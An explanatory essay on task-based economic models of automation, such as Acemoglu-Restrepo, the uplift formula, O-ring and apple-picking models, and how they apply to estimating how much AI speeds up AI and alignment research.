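# Task-based models of automation and the automation of AI and alignment research

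## Automation by task rather than by occupation

In task-based models of automation, a firm or a whole economy produces its output by completing many separate tasks, and machines take over those tasks one by one. A task is a unit of work that produces one input to a larger output and that an employer can assign to a person or a machine. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) gives the example of a smartphone. Producing one requires designing it, making the chip, battery and camera, assembling the parts, checking quality, managing inventory, and advertising and shipping the phone. Craft workers, low-skill workers or robots could do the assembly.

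Economists developed these models to explain wages, employment and growth. People who study AI have since applied them to AI research (all work to improve AI systems, including engineering) and to alignment research (work to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and to check whether they do).

Earlier labour economics mostly used a single production function for the whole economy, in which technology multiplied the output of skilled or unskilled workers across everything they did. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that in such a model, a technology that makes skilled workers more productive always raises the real wages of low-skill workers too, even as inequality grows. In the United States, however, the real wages of less-educated workers stagnated or fell over several decades. A model in which machines can take over part of a person's work can produce that result.

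### 47% of jobs, or 9%

The choice between occupations and tasks can change an estimate by a factor of five. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They used a US Department of Labor database that describes the work in 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these occupations by hand, marking one as automatable only if they considered all of its tasks automatable. They then trained a statistical classifier to predict the labels from nine attributes that represented what was hard to automate, such as manual dexterity, originality and negotiation. The classifier gave each occupation a single probability of automation, which applied to everyone in it, and anything above 70% counted as high risk.

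Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, kept those scores and the 70% threshold but assessed individual workers' jobs instead of whole occupations. They used a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which workers report what they do in their jobs. They estimated how Frey and Osborne's scores varied with those tasks (and with education, income and some other characteristics), then predicted a score for each worker's job. Only 9% of US workers scored above the threshold, the same as the average across 21 countries.

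Occupations rated as highly automatable can still include work that involves other people. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% chance of automation, yet only 24% of those clerks can do their job with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% chance, and only 4% of them can work without either.

The 9% figure also needs some caution, because predicted values from a regression cluster closer to the average than the scores used to fit it, so fewer people will exceed a fixed 70% threshold for reasons that have little to do with tasks. A later OECD working paper, summarised in the Business Council of British Columbia's *Automation Trends Around the World* (2018), also looked at tasks within jobs and put the figure at 14% across 32 countries, with another 32% of jobs "quite" vulnerable. Both the 47% and the 9% estimate what machines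 could technically do, not how many jobs will be lost, and both are based on the same 70 judgements made in or before 2013. The contrast between them is better evidence about method than about the future of work. A single label for a whole occupation ignores differences among the people in it and among the tasks each of them does.

### Where the task model came from

Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, trace the first model of this kind to Champernowne in 1961. The modern line begins with Zeira (1998). *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* studies innovations that need less labour but more capital. Producers adopt these innovations only where wages are high enough to make them worth buying, so they spread in productive countries but not in others, which widens the gap between the two groups. As Nakamura and Zeira acknowledge, the model also implies that labour's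 share of income goes to zero in the long run, which doesn't fit the historical record.

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) argue that computers replace people in tasks done by following explicit rules, whether at a desk or on a production line, and complement them in problem-solving and complex communication. Their model could account for 60% of the estimated shift in demand towards college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998. They attribute almost half of the explained shift to changes in tasks within occupations whose names had stayed the same, which statistics on occupations alone would not have shown.

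Automation did not stay limited to tasks with explicit rules. Levy and Murnane wrote in 2004 that a left turn against oncoming traffic involved too many factors for anyone to find the rules a driver follows. Six years later, as Frey and Osborne recount, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. The distinction between tasks survived, but specific lists of tasks that machines cannot do have tended to become outdated.

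Acemoglu and Autor combined earlier ideas in a general model in 2011. It has workers of low, middle and high skill and a continuous range of tasks from simple to complex. More skilled workers have an advantage in more complex tasks. Unlike earlier work, the model distinguishes technology that makes workers better at their tasks from technology that takes tasks from them. *The Race Between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2016), the working paper behind their 2018 article, added the creation of new tasks, which counteracts automation.

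### How the model assigns work

Suppose a firm needs to check invoices and settle disputes with suppliers. In this hypothetical example, a person costs 30 dollars an hour and can check 10 invoices or settle 2 disputes in that time. A machine costs 300 dollars an hour and can check 1,000 invoices or settle 4 disputes. Checking an invoice then costs 3 dollars with a person and 30 cents with the machine, so the firm automates that task. Settling a dispute costs 15 dollars with a person and 75 dollars with the machine, so the firm has a person do it, even though the machine settles twice as many per hour.

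Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, state the rule in a form equivalent to this one. The firm gives task $i$ to capital whenever

$$\frac{r}{k_i} \le \frac{w}{l_i}$$

where $w$ is the cost of an hour of labour, $r$ the cost of an hour of machine time, and $l_i$ and $k_i$ are the amounts of the task that each completes in an hour. Each side is simply the cost of one unit of the task.

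Comparative advantage determines who does each task. It is how much better the machine is than the person at one task, relative to how much better it is at others. Here the machine is 100 times as fast as the person at invoices and twice as fast at disputes, but its time costs ten times as much. At that price, the machine is cheaper for invoices and the person is cheaper for disputes, even though the machine is faster at both.

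The firm's tasks can be arranged in a row, with those where machines have the greatest advantage on the left. In the simplest case, one line divides them, with capital doing everything to its left and labour everything to its right. Automation moves the line to the right. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's version, the line can be held back either because machines can't do the next task or because they are too expensive to use for it. It can therefore move because of an invention, because machine time gets cheaper, or because wages rise. If the price of the machine in the example falls from 300 dollars an hour to 45, a dispute costs 11.25 dollars by machine, and the person loses that task as well, even though the machine's abilities haven't changed.

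### What happens when the line moves

Automation first has a displacement effect, in which people lose tasks to machines and labour's share of income falls. Acemoglu and colleagues compared 500 groups of US workers, defined by traits such as education, age and sex, between 1980 and 2016. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups and its hours worked per person fell by 8.2%.

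The productivity effect works against this displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2015), in *The Race between Machine and Man*, an earlier draft of their paper, describe it as the gain from replacing labour with cheaper capital, which raises productivity and with it the demand for all inputs, including labour. Its size depends on how much cheaper the machine is. If the machine in the example costs 59 dollars an hour, it settles a dispute for 14.75 dollars, so the firm replaces the person entirely but saves less than 2%. At 20 dollars an hour, the firm saves two thirds. Displacement is the same in both cases, so automation can hurt workers badly while adding very little to output.

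Jones and Tonetti add that if machines improve gradually, a firm automates a task when a machine and a person cost the same, so the switch itself yields no gain. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve quickly at the task. They estimate that machines in the US economy have improved at their tasks at least five percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. They also estimate that if the set of automated tasks in private business had stayed as it was in 1950, essentially none of the productivity growth up to 2023 would have occurred. They describe the paper as very preliminary, and they estimated how many tasks had been automated by asking ChatGPT, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

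The third effect comes from new tasks in which people have the comparative advantage. Railways and steamships replaced coachmen and sailors, and they also created work for engineers, machinists, conductors and managers. Acemoglu and Restrepo use this to answer the economist Wassily Leontief, who had suggested that workers might go the way of horses after the arrival of engines. Horses had no comparative advantage in the new, more complex tasks, and people did. In 2000 about 70% of US software developers held job titles that were new, and the extra growth of occupations with new titles explains about half of the growth in US employment between 1980 and 2007. (A new title is a rough proxy for a new task, and occupations that are about to grow may attract new titles anyway.)

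The theory doesn't guarantee that new tasks will appear as fast as old ones are automated. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, machines end up doing every task if capital is cheap enough relative to labour in the long run. The argument about horses also depends on people being better than machines, relative to cost, at whatever work comes next. This was true with steam engines and spreadsheets, but it is an open question whether it will be true with AI systems that can learn new tasks themselves, and historical data can't answer it.

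### Complements and substitutes among tasks

The firm's output depends on how the tasks combine as well as on who does each one. Economists summarise how tasks combine in one number, the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If one task becomes 1% more expensive relative to another, the firm reduces its use of that task relative to the other by roughly σ%.

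Building a brick wall requires mixing mortar and laying bricks. Doubling the mortar doesn't produce more wall if the bricklayer works at the same pace. These tasks are complements, with σ below 1. A shop that wants customers can print leaflets or make phone calls, and if leaflets become cheaper, it can print more and call fewer people. These tasks are substitutes, with σ above 1.

Acemoglu and Restrepo combine the tasks in a formula that allows either case. Leaving out a constant, output is

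$$Y=\left(\int_{N-1}^{N} y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,di\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $y(i)$ is the amount of task $i$ that gets done. The integral adds up a range of tasks from the simplest in use, at $N-1$, to the newest and most complex, at $N$. A new task raises $N$ and pushes the simplest one out.

Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1 in a real economy. Nakamura and Zeira need it above 1 because they assume that producers adopt every new task. Jones and Tonetti set it below 1 and treat tasks as "weak links", so total output stays finite even with unlimited output of some tasks, as long as others lag. An additional task could then easily lower output, because it can hold up the rest. They therefore model progress as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with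 a satellite-guided tractor. The choice of σ matters a great deal for forecasts because it determines whether the tasks left to people become less important or limit the pace of overall growth.

σ describes how easily one task substitutes for another, not how easily a machine replaces a worker. Within a single task, these models treat people and machines as perfect substitutes that differ only in speed and cost. A machine can therefore replace someone completely in one task and make their other tasks more valuable. Frey and Osborne expected this in law. They rated paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk, and thought automated legal research would complement lawyers' work.

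### Two questions about researchers

AI research includes choosing a problem, designing an experiment, writing and debugging code, running it on large computers and interpreting the results. The part aimed at making systems more capable is called capabilities research. Alignment research involves much of the same work, plus tasks such as building tests that would expose a system that behaves well only when observed, or judging whether the evidence is good enough to trust a system. The question "Can AI replace a researcher?" is about the whole occupation. Under the rule Frey and Osborne used to label occupations, the answer is "no" until every task can be automated. They rated science and engineering at low risk because the work requires creativity, but the same paper cites a system that automated the design of models for data, which they called the core creative task in statistics.

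AI could take over more research tasks for years without being able to replace researchers. Suppose AI handles nine out of ten tasks in each of two laboratories. The tenth task used to occupy researchers for an hour a week in the first laboratory and four days a week in the second. Neither laboratory can replace its researchers, but the first has far more time to redirect. How much more research each laboratory gets depends on the share of time that the automated tasks used to take, how much faster they now go, and σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

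## How much faster research gets when some of its tasks are automated

Suppose AI makes those nine tasks ten times as fast in both laboratories. In the first, they used to fill 39 hours of a 40-hour week and now take 3.9 hours. With the hour for the tenth task, a week's work takes 4.9 hours, so research goes about eight times as fast. In the second laboratory, the nine tasks used to fill one day in five and now take a tenth of a day. The other four days of work take as long as before, so research goes only about 1.2 times as fast.

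Uplift is the factor by which AI increases research output per researcher. Here the uplift is ten on each of the nine tasks, but for research as a whole it is about eight in one laboratory and 1.2 in the other.

This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of tasks as before, but researchers can change the mix to some extent. If writing code becomes faster, for example, they can run five quick analyses instead of thinking hard about which one to run. How much this helps depends on σ.

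### The uplift formula

Let $s$ be the task share, the part of researchers' original working time that went to the tasks AI now speeds up, and let $a$ be the factor by which those tasks speed up. Output combines two groups of tasks in the same way as Acemoglu and Restrepo's formula does:

$$Y=\left[(1-s)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,x^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}+s^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}\,z^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

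Here $x$ is how much researchers get done on the unchanged tasks, and $z$ is how much gets done on the tasks that AI speeds up. Before AI, $x=1-s$ and $z=s$, so output is 1.

With AI, a unit of the faster tasks takes only $1/a$ as much time. By the definition of σ, researchers then do $a^{\sigma}$ times as much of them relative to the other tasks. The time they spend on the faster tasks, relative to the rest, therefore changes by a factor of $a^{\sigma}/a=a^{\sigma-1}$. Their total time hasn't changed, so they now divide it in the ratio $1-s$ to $s\,a^{\sigma-1}$. Putting the new amounts of each task into the formula for output and simplifying gives the uplift:

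$$U=\left[(1-s)+s\,a^{\sigma-1}\right]^{\frac{1}{\sigma-1}}$$

When σ is 0, this becomes $U=1/\left[(1-s)+s/a\right]$, which is the calculation for the two laboratories. Computer scientists know it as Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. When σ is exactly 1 the formula divides by zero, but its value approaches $a^{s}$ as σ gets close to 1. (Near that point $a^{\sigma-1}$ is roughly $1+(\sigma-1)\ln a$, so $\ln U$ approaches $s\ln a$.)

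If AI makes half of the original work ten times as fast, so that $s=0.5$ and $a=10$, the results are:

| σ | Uplift on research as a whole | Time spent on the faster tasks afterwards | Ceiling on uplift as $a$ grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 9% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 24% | 4 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% | none |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% | none |

The ceilings exist because, when σ is below 1, the term $s\,a^{\sigma-1}$ shrinks towards zero as $a$ grows. This leaves $\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$, which depends only on σ and the share of the original time spent on tasks that haven't sped up. These tasks become bottlenecks, limiting total output because other tasks can't replace them.

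Close to the ceiling, speeding up additional tasks helps far more than speeding up the same ones further. If σ is 0.5 and the sped-up tasks make up half of the original work, raising $a$ from 10 to 100 increases the uplift from 2.3 to 3.3. Keeping $a$ at 10 but extending it to nine tenths of the original work increases the uplift from 2.3 to 6.8.

It's easy to mismeasure $s$. With σ at 0.5, a laboratory that first surveyed its researchers after they had adopted AI would find them spending 24% of their time on the tasks AI had sped up. If it used that figure for $s$, it would estimate an uplift of 1.4 instead of the true 2.3.

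The formula also assumes that people are just as productive when they spend the freed time on other tasks. Someone who has spent ten years writing code may not be good at choosing experiments. If people couldn't move between tasks at all, then with σ at 0.5 the uplift would be 1.8 instead of 2.3, and the ceiling would be 2 instead of 4. Economists differ on this assumption, which accounts for some of the differences between their published figures.

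### Applying it to research budgets

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, derives the same formula for research in any field. In his model, a laboratory divides a fixed budget between people and machines, so $s$ is a share of spending instead of time, and the uplift is the increase in progress per dollar. "Machines" here includes everything from AI to microscopes and particle accelerators.

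Labour accounts for about two thirds of research and development spending in the US and other rich countries. Jones therefore sets the machines' share at one third and supposes that they become infinitely productive at everything they currently do. With σ at 0.5, progress would be 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of the work in that third, because the rest needs buildings, materials and telescopes, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

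Research speeds up much more if AI also takes over tasks from people. If infinitely productive machines took over 25% of what human researchers do, progress could be up to 4 times as fast, and if they took over 90%, up to 225 times. Jones also calculates what a tenfold acceleration would require, assuming that machines start out doing half of all research tasks. They would have to take over at least roughly half of the human tasks as well, however productive they became. If they took over 60%, they would need to become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if they took over 80%, about 10 times.

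He uses this to assess a scenario from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in which a data centre holds millions of AI systems that think like geniuses and work much faster than people. If σ is 0.5, these systems would not speed up research tenfold in a field where more than half of the human research tasks must be done away from a computer. They might do so in mathematics or software design, where almost all of the work is thinking.

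All of this depends on σ, and the evidence about its value in research is thin. Jones cites his study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found σ below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5. But they estimated σ from differences in the people who worked on each project, and machines may not combine with people the way people combine with each other.

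Jones also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand and takes his computer a minute, but economics hasn't sped up by nearly that much. I think this is only weak evidence about σ, though the argument is stronger when it covers many tools.

If a task that took 5% of economists' time became five million times as fast, so that a working lifetime of it took about a minute, their output would only double, even with σ at 1. Telescopes, microscopes and spectrometers have improved on human senses by similarly huge factors, and it would be odd if all of them had replaced only trivial shares of the work.

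### Weak links in the wider economy

Jones and Tonetti apply the same reasoning to the whole economy. In March 2026 they lowered two of their historical estimates. They now estimate that machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's, and that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later productivity growth in private business.

Their accounting divides productivity growth into two parts. The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus everything unrelated to automation. The other part is how much faster machines improve than people, multiplied by capital's share of income. For US private business since 1950, the baseline is about −0.1% a year, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital's share averages 0.35. The total, −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, roughly matches actual growth of 1.2% a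 year, essentially all of it from machines.

Growth continued because firms kept moving machines into new tasks. Better machines alone would not have been enough, because when σ is below 1, a task that becomes cheap takes up a smaller share of spending, just as the faster tasks in the table drop from half of researchers' time to 24% or 9%. Computers' share of income in US private business, for example, fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew rapidly. Jones and Tonetti calculate that without new automation since 1950, capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements in machines would have added almost nothing.

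However, the historical estimate is sensitive to errors in ChatGPT's automation rates. If ChatGPT overstated them by a factor of two, the lower bound on the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures with σ set at 0.3. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above trend (19% in the January version of the paper). If every machine in the economy improves as fast as machines in the computer industry have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Growth accelerates slowly in both cases because the tasks people still do limit output until very few of those tasks remain. If 5% of tasks could never be automated, infinite productivity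 in the other 95% would raise output only 3.6-fold.

They also calculate some one-off effects. Software is about 2% of the US economy, and making it infinitely productive would raise output by 2% with σ at 0.5 and by less than 1% with σ at 0.3. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise output by just under a fifth with σ at 0.3, if the people who used to do the cognitive work stayed idle. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, the uplift formula would give a gain of 78%. The economy would probably gain much less than that at first, because an accountant can't quickly become an electrician, but a researcher can switch from writing code to reading results much more easily.

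Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the general argument without most of the mathematics. A desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times as productive, because someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He considers it quite possible that AI will accelerate growth, but expects large gains only once the vast majority of weak links are gone. Harm could come sooner, because an attacker needs to break only one link. For example, an AI that was superhuman at software engineering alone could help someone hack a virology laboratory or the financial system.

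History gives this view some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), citing the published version of the essay, reports that US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet. None of these technologies visibly changed the long-run rate, but all of them may have been needed to maintain it.

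Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI executives to weak links. Forecasts also depend heavily on the expected pace of automation. Bayesian Investor (2026), replying to Charles Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects automation to come earlier than Jones assumes, and so forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario the reply attributes to Jones.

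### When one task affects another

The uplift formula treats each task as something that researchers can speed up separately. Two recent models drop that assumption.

The O-ring model multiplies the qualities of a project's tasks, so one badly done task can spoil the whole project. It is named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a programmer whose code only partly works. If an experiment has ten steps and researchers get each one right 95% of the time, the whole experiment is right only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}\approx0.60$).

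In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) use this structure to study a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, the worker can spend more time on the rest. Suppose a machine takes over eight of the ten steps and gets each right 95% of the time, as the researcher did. If the extra time lets the researcher get each of the other two right 99% of the time, the experiment succeeds 65% of the time instead of 60%, even though the machine is no better than the researcher at any step.

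Multiplication also makes the value of automating one task depend on how well the others are done. Suppose two steps each succeed half the time and the rest always succeed, so the experiment works 25% of the time. A perfect machine for one step raises this to 50%, and perfect machines for both raise it to 100%. If each machine costs as much as 30 percentage points of success are worth, buying one isn't worthwhile because it adds only 25 points, but buying both is, because they cost 60 points and add 75. Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, and may do so suddenly even when machines improve smoothly. They also find that partial automation can raise workers' income, because it makes the remaining bottleneck tasks more valuable. Measuring the share of a job that AI can do will therefore tend to overstate how many workers it displaces.

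Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, look at the order in which people do tasks. When a person uses AI for a single step, they have to instruct it, check the result, and try again if it fails. When AI does several adjacent steps, which Demirer and colleagues call an AI chain, it can pass its work from one step to the next, and the person checks only the end result.

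Giving AI a step that a researcher does faster by hand can still save time if it lets AI do several steps in a row. Suppose a researcher has to write an analysis script, choose some settings and produce a report, which take 60, 10 and 60 minutes by hand. With AI, each attempt at a step takes 10 minutes of the researcher's time and succeeds 90% of the time for the script, 60% for the settings and 90% for the report. If AI is used for each step separately, the script takes the researcher about 11 minutes on average, the settings 17 and the report 11. It's then faster to choose the settings by hand and use AI for the other two steps, for a total of 32 minutes. But if AI does all three steps in a row and the researcher checks only the report, each full attempt takes 10 minutes of the researcher's time and succeeds 49% of the time, so the average total is 21 minutes.

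A tiny improvement in one of the AI's abilities can suddenly change the researcher's job from doing a step to checking a finished report. If the AI succeeded at choosing settings only 38% of the time, the researcher should still do that step, but at 39% it becomes slightly faster to let the AI run the whole chain. The switch itself saves very little time, but from then on every improvement in the AI shortens the whole chain.

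Demirer and colleagues tested the model with data on tasks in many occupations, including records of which tasks people actually used AI for. Tasks done by AI tended to be next to each other in the workflow. Occupations in which the tasks suited to AI were scattered through the workflow used AI less, even when the same amount of work was suitable. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, they were more likely to be automated where AI did the neighbouring steps. These results fit the model, but the order of the tasks was generated by GPT, and adjacent tasks may simply resemble each other in ways the data don't capture.

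Both models imply that, in research, $s$ and $a$ depend on how the automated tasks are arranged as well as on which tasks they are. Scattered tasks need a check after each one, which keeps $a$ low. A long chain of tasks needs fewer checks but has more steps that can fail.

### More code than releases

Software should be one of the easier places to avoid bottlenecks. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, points out that testing a drug or a chip requires physical processes, whereas AI can write, run and test software thousands of times entirely on a computer.

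Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180%, while software releases rose by only 30%. As the bottleneck view predicts, most of the extra coding didn't turn into extra finished products.

The finding constrains σ less than it might seem to. If σ were 0, every release would need the same amount of coding as before, so coding and releases would rise by the same percentage. The gap between them means either that developers now put more code into each release or that much of the new code is unfinished, unused or of little value. If the first explanation is right and 180% is typical (it is the top of a range), the uplift formula can fit both numbers with several values of σ. With σ at 0.5, coding would have become about six times as fast and originally taken about a fifth of the work, and releases could never rise by more than about 60%. With σ at 1,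 coding would have become 2.8 times as fast and originally taken a quarter of the work, and releases could rise without limit. Measuring how developers' time has shifted would help distinguish these cases.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*, which warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Human review of all that code then became a new bottleneck, which Anthropic describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Its staff also came up with far more ideas and tools than the company had the capacity to pursue.

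### Automating the next bottleneck

Companies try to relieve bottlenecks such as code review. Anthropic now has Claude, its AI model, review proposed changes before they enter the codebase. In a retrospective test, the company found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is useful, but it would have missed the other two thirds, so the test doesn't show that people can stop reviewing code.

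Companies also have more incentive to automate a bottleneck as their other tasks speed up. Suppose coding originally takes 50% of work time, review takes 20%, and σ is 0. Making review ten times as fast would raise output by 22% if nothing else had changed. If coding is already ten times as fast, the same improvement in review raises output by 49%, because review has grown to more than a third of work time.

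Teams can also redesign the work to need less of the bottleneck task. They might have people read only the riskiest changes and rely on automatic tests for the others, or check a finished feature instead of each piece of code. This is similar to building a longer AI chain and has the same weakness. If ten unchecked steps each succeed 95% of the time, the whole sequence still fails about 40% of the time, so removing checks saves time only if the steps are reliable or mistakes are quick to fix.

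Jones and Tonetti's history is compatible with this reply, since they attribute most past growth to moving machines into new tasks. They disagree with more optimistic forecasters mainly about how long that takes. They estimate that US private business has automated about 1.7% of its remaining human tasks each year, a rate that would halve them in roughly 40 years. The rate in the computer industry has been 4.2%, which would halve them in about 16. An AI company that could automate code review a year or two after it became a bottleneck, and then do the same for each later bottleneck, would be moving far faster than either. But the tasks left at each stage are the ones earlier systems couldn't do, so success with code review is only limited evidence about how quickly the others will follow.

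## How research tasks differ from production tasks

A firm that automates invoice checking benefits every time a new invoice arrives. Task-based models of production assume this kind of repetition. They also assume that each unit of a task has a known value, and that a firm can compare the cost of having a person do it with the cost of using a machine. Research tasks differ from these assumptions in six ways, not all of which suggest that automation is further away.

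### Nobody needs the same result twice

Once someone has found a faster way to train a model, finding it again adds nothing. A phone factory with four times the capacity can make four times as many phones every year, but a laboratory that expands as much has to keep finding new improvements, which tend to get harder to find.

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while progress per researcher was falling sharply. By the time they wrote, doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

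Suppose a laboratory takes a year to double the efficiency of its algorithms, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. With the same staff, the next two doublings take two years and four years. If AI makes research four times as fast, the three doublings take three months, six months and a year. After nine months the laboratory has completed two doublings, but the third takes a year, as the first would have without AI, and each later doubling still takes twice as long as the one before.

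Economists dispute how general this pattern is. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) found that US firms now get more patents per unit of research spending, but that the part of their growth that patents don't explain has declined. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, though, because they can vary enormously in importance. For AI, algorithmic improvement is the more relevant measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites historical studies of software and AI suggesting that progress would slow if research effort stopped growing.

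AI also benefits when a result is needed only once. A factory can't use a machine that makes a part correctly one time in 35. But when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an AI agent (a system that works on a task by itself, running code and reacting to the results) to improve the training of a small language model, it tried about 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that helped, which together made training about 11% faster. The other 680 or so did little harm because a quick test showed which changes to keep.

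### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) uses Karpathy's experiment, among other cases, to motivate a model of what agents can contribute on their own. The model treats improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree, each of which can be picked only once. People can reach every apple. Agents are cheaper but can reach only the low ones.

Let $\lambda$ be the share of apples within the agent's reach. A laboratory spends $x_H$ on people and $x_A$ on agents, and each unit of spending finds unpicked apples at rates $r_H$ and $r_A$. The share of apples left on the tree is

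$$\underbrace{\lambda\, e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A}}_{\text{low apples}}+\underbrace{(1-\lambda)\,e^{-r_H x_H}}_{\text{high apples}}$$

People reduce both terms, while agents reduce only the first. Because of the exponentials, each unit of spending yields a constant fraction of the apples still within reach, so returns diminish as fewer remain.

Suppose agents can reach 30% of the apples, and that $r_H$ is 0.05 and $r_A$ is 0.5 when spending is measured in weeks of a researcher's pay. For one week's pay, a researcher then finds about 5% of the remaining apples. For the same money, agents find 39% of the ones they can reach.

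| Total spending (weeks of pay) | Apples picked by agents alone | Apples picked by people alone | Apples picked with the best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 5% | 12% |
| 7 | 29% | 30% | 37% |
| 20 | 30% | 63% | 67% |

The agents start faster and then stall. With the best mix, the laboratory spends on agents until another dollar there would find no more apples than a dollar spent on people. Setting those two returns equal gives the amount at which it should switch:

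$$\bar{x}_A=\frac{\ln\left[\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\left(\frac{r_A}{r_H}-1\right)\right]}{r_A}$$

This holds as long as $\lambda r_A > r_H$; otherwise agents aren't worth using at all. In the example, the switch comes after 2.7 weeks' worth of pay, and all further spending goes to people.

Under this model, it makes sense to measure an agent by the amount of spending at which people catch up with it, which is about 7 weeks' pay in the example. Such figures shouldn't be added together. For 2.7 weeks' pay, the agent picks 22% of the apples, but spending the same amount on it again yields less than 6% more. People pick 13% for the first 2.7 weeks' pay and 11% for the second. An agent can therefore be worth seven weeks of a researcher's time on code that no agent has worked on, but almost nothing when run on the same code again a few days later.

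This makes the starting point of any test very important. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it has the model speed up some code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The test therefore shows that newer agents can find harder improvements, but not how many improvements remain for them to find in the code that Anthropic's researchers have already optimised.

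Cunningham and Shetty, reading the evidence loosely, estimate the value of agents in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and around a month in another. The gap between these estimates shows that the measurement is still rough.

Their account of progress also differs from the uplift formula, in which AI speeds up research for as long as researchers use it. In their account, a new agent lowers the stock of unpicked apples once, and people then continue picking at their old proportional rate. Each stronger agent lowers the stock again. AI companies release models so often that these jumps could easily look like smooth progress from outside.

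The model assumes people search the whole tree at random, but in practice they have probably picked many of the low apples already, which would make agents less useful on heavily optimised code than the equation implies. On the other hand, the model also leaves out that a human discovery can open up new easy improvements for agents, and that agents help people pick faster. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge all of this except that people favour low apples, and note that their model treats thinking as the only input to research.

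They also sketch a version in which agents work on AI itself, so that picking apples makes the next agent taller. If $F(\lambda_t)$ is the number of apples below the agent's reach in generation $t$, and people have picked a share $h_t$ of the ones above it, the total harvest and the next agent's reach are

$$a_t=F(\lambda_t)+h_t\,[F(1)-F(\lambda_t)],\qquad \lambda_{t+1}=\beta\,\max\{0,\;a_t-\bar{a}\}$$

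where $\bar{a}$ is the harvest needed to build the first useful agent and $\beta$ is how much reach each further apple adds. Raising the reach slightly gives access to new apples in proportion to their density at that height, $f(\lambda)$. The gains sustain themselves without more human work if $\beta f(\lambda)>1$. That condition assumes people haven't picked any of the apples at that height. If they have picked a share $h$ of them, the equations require $\beta(1-h)f(\lambda)>1$, which is harder to meet. A tree with many apples low down and few higher up would produce a burst of progress followed by a stall.

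### A few results can carry most of the value

In production, a machine that does slightly worse work is usually worth slightly less. Research doesn't follow this rule if most of its value comes from a few results. Suppose nine of a researcher's ten ideas are worth 1 each and the tenth is worth 91. An AI system that produces only the nine ordinary ideas matches 90% of the researcher's ideas but delivers 9% of their value.

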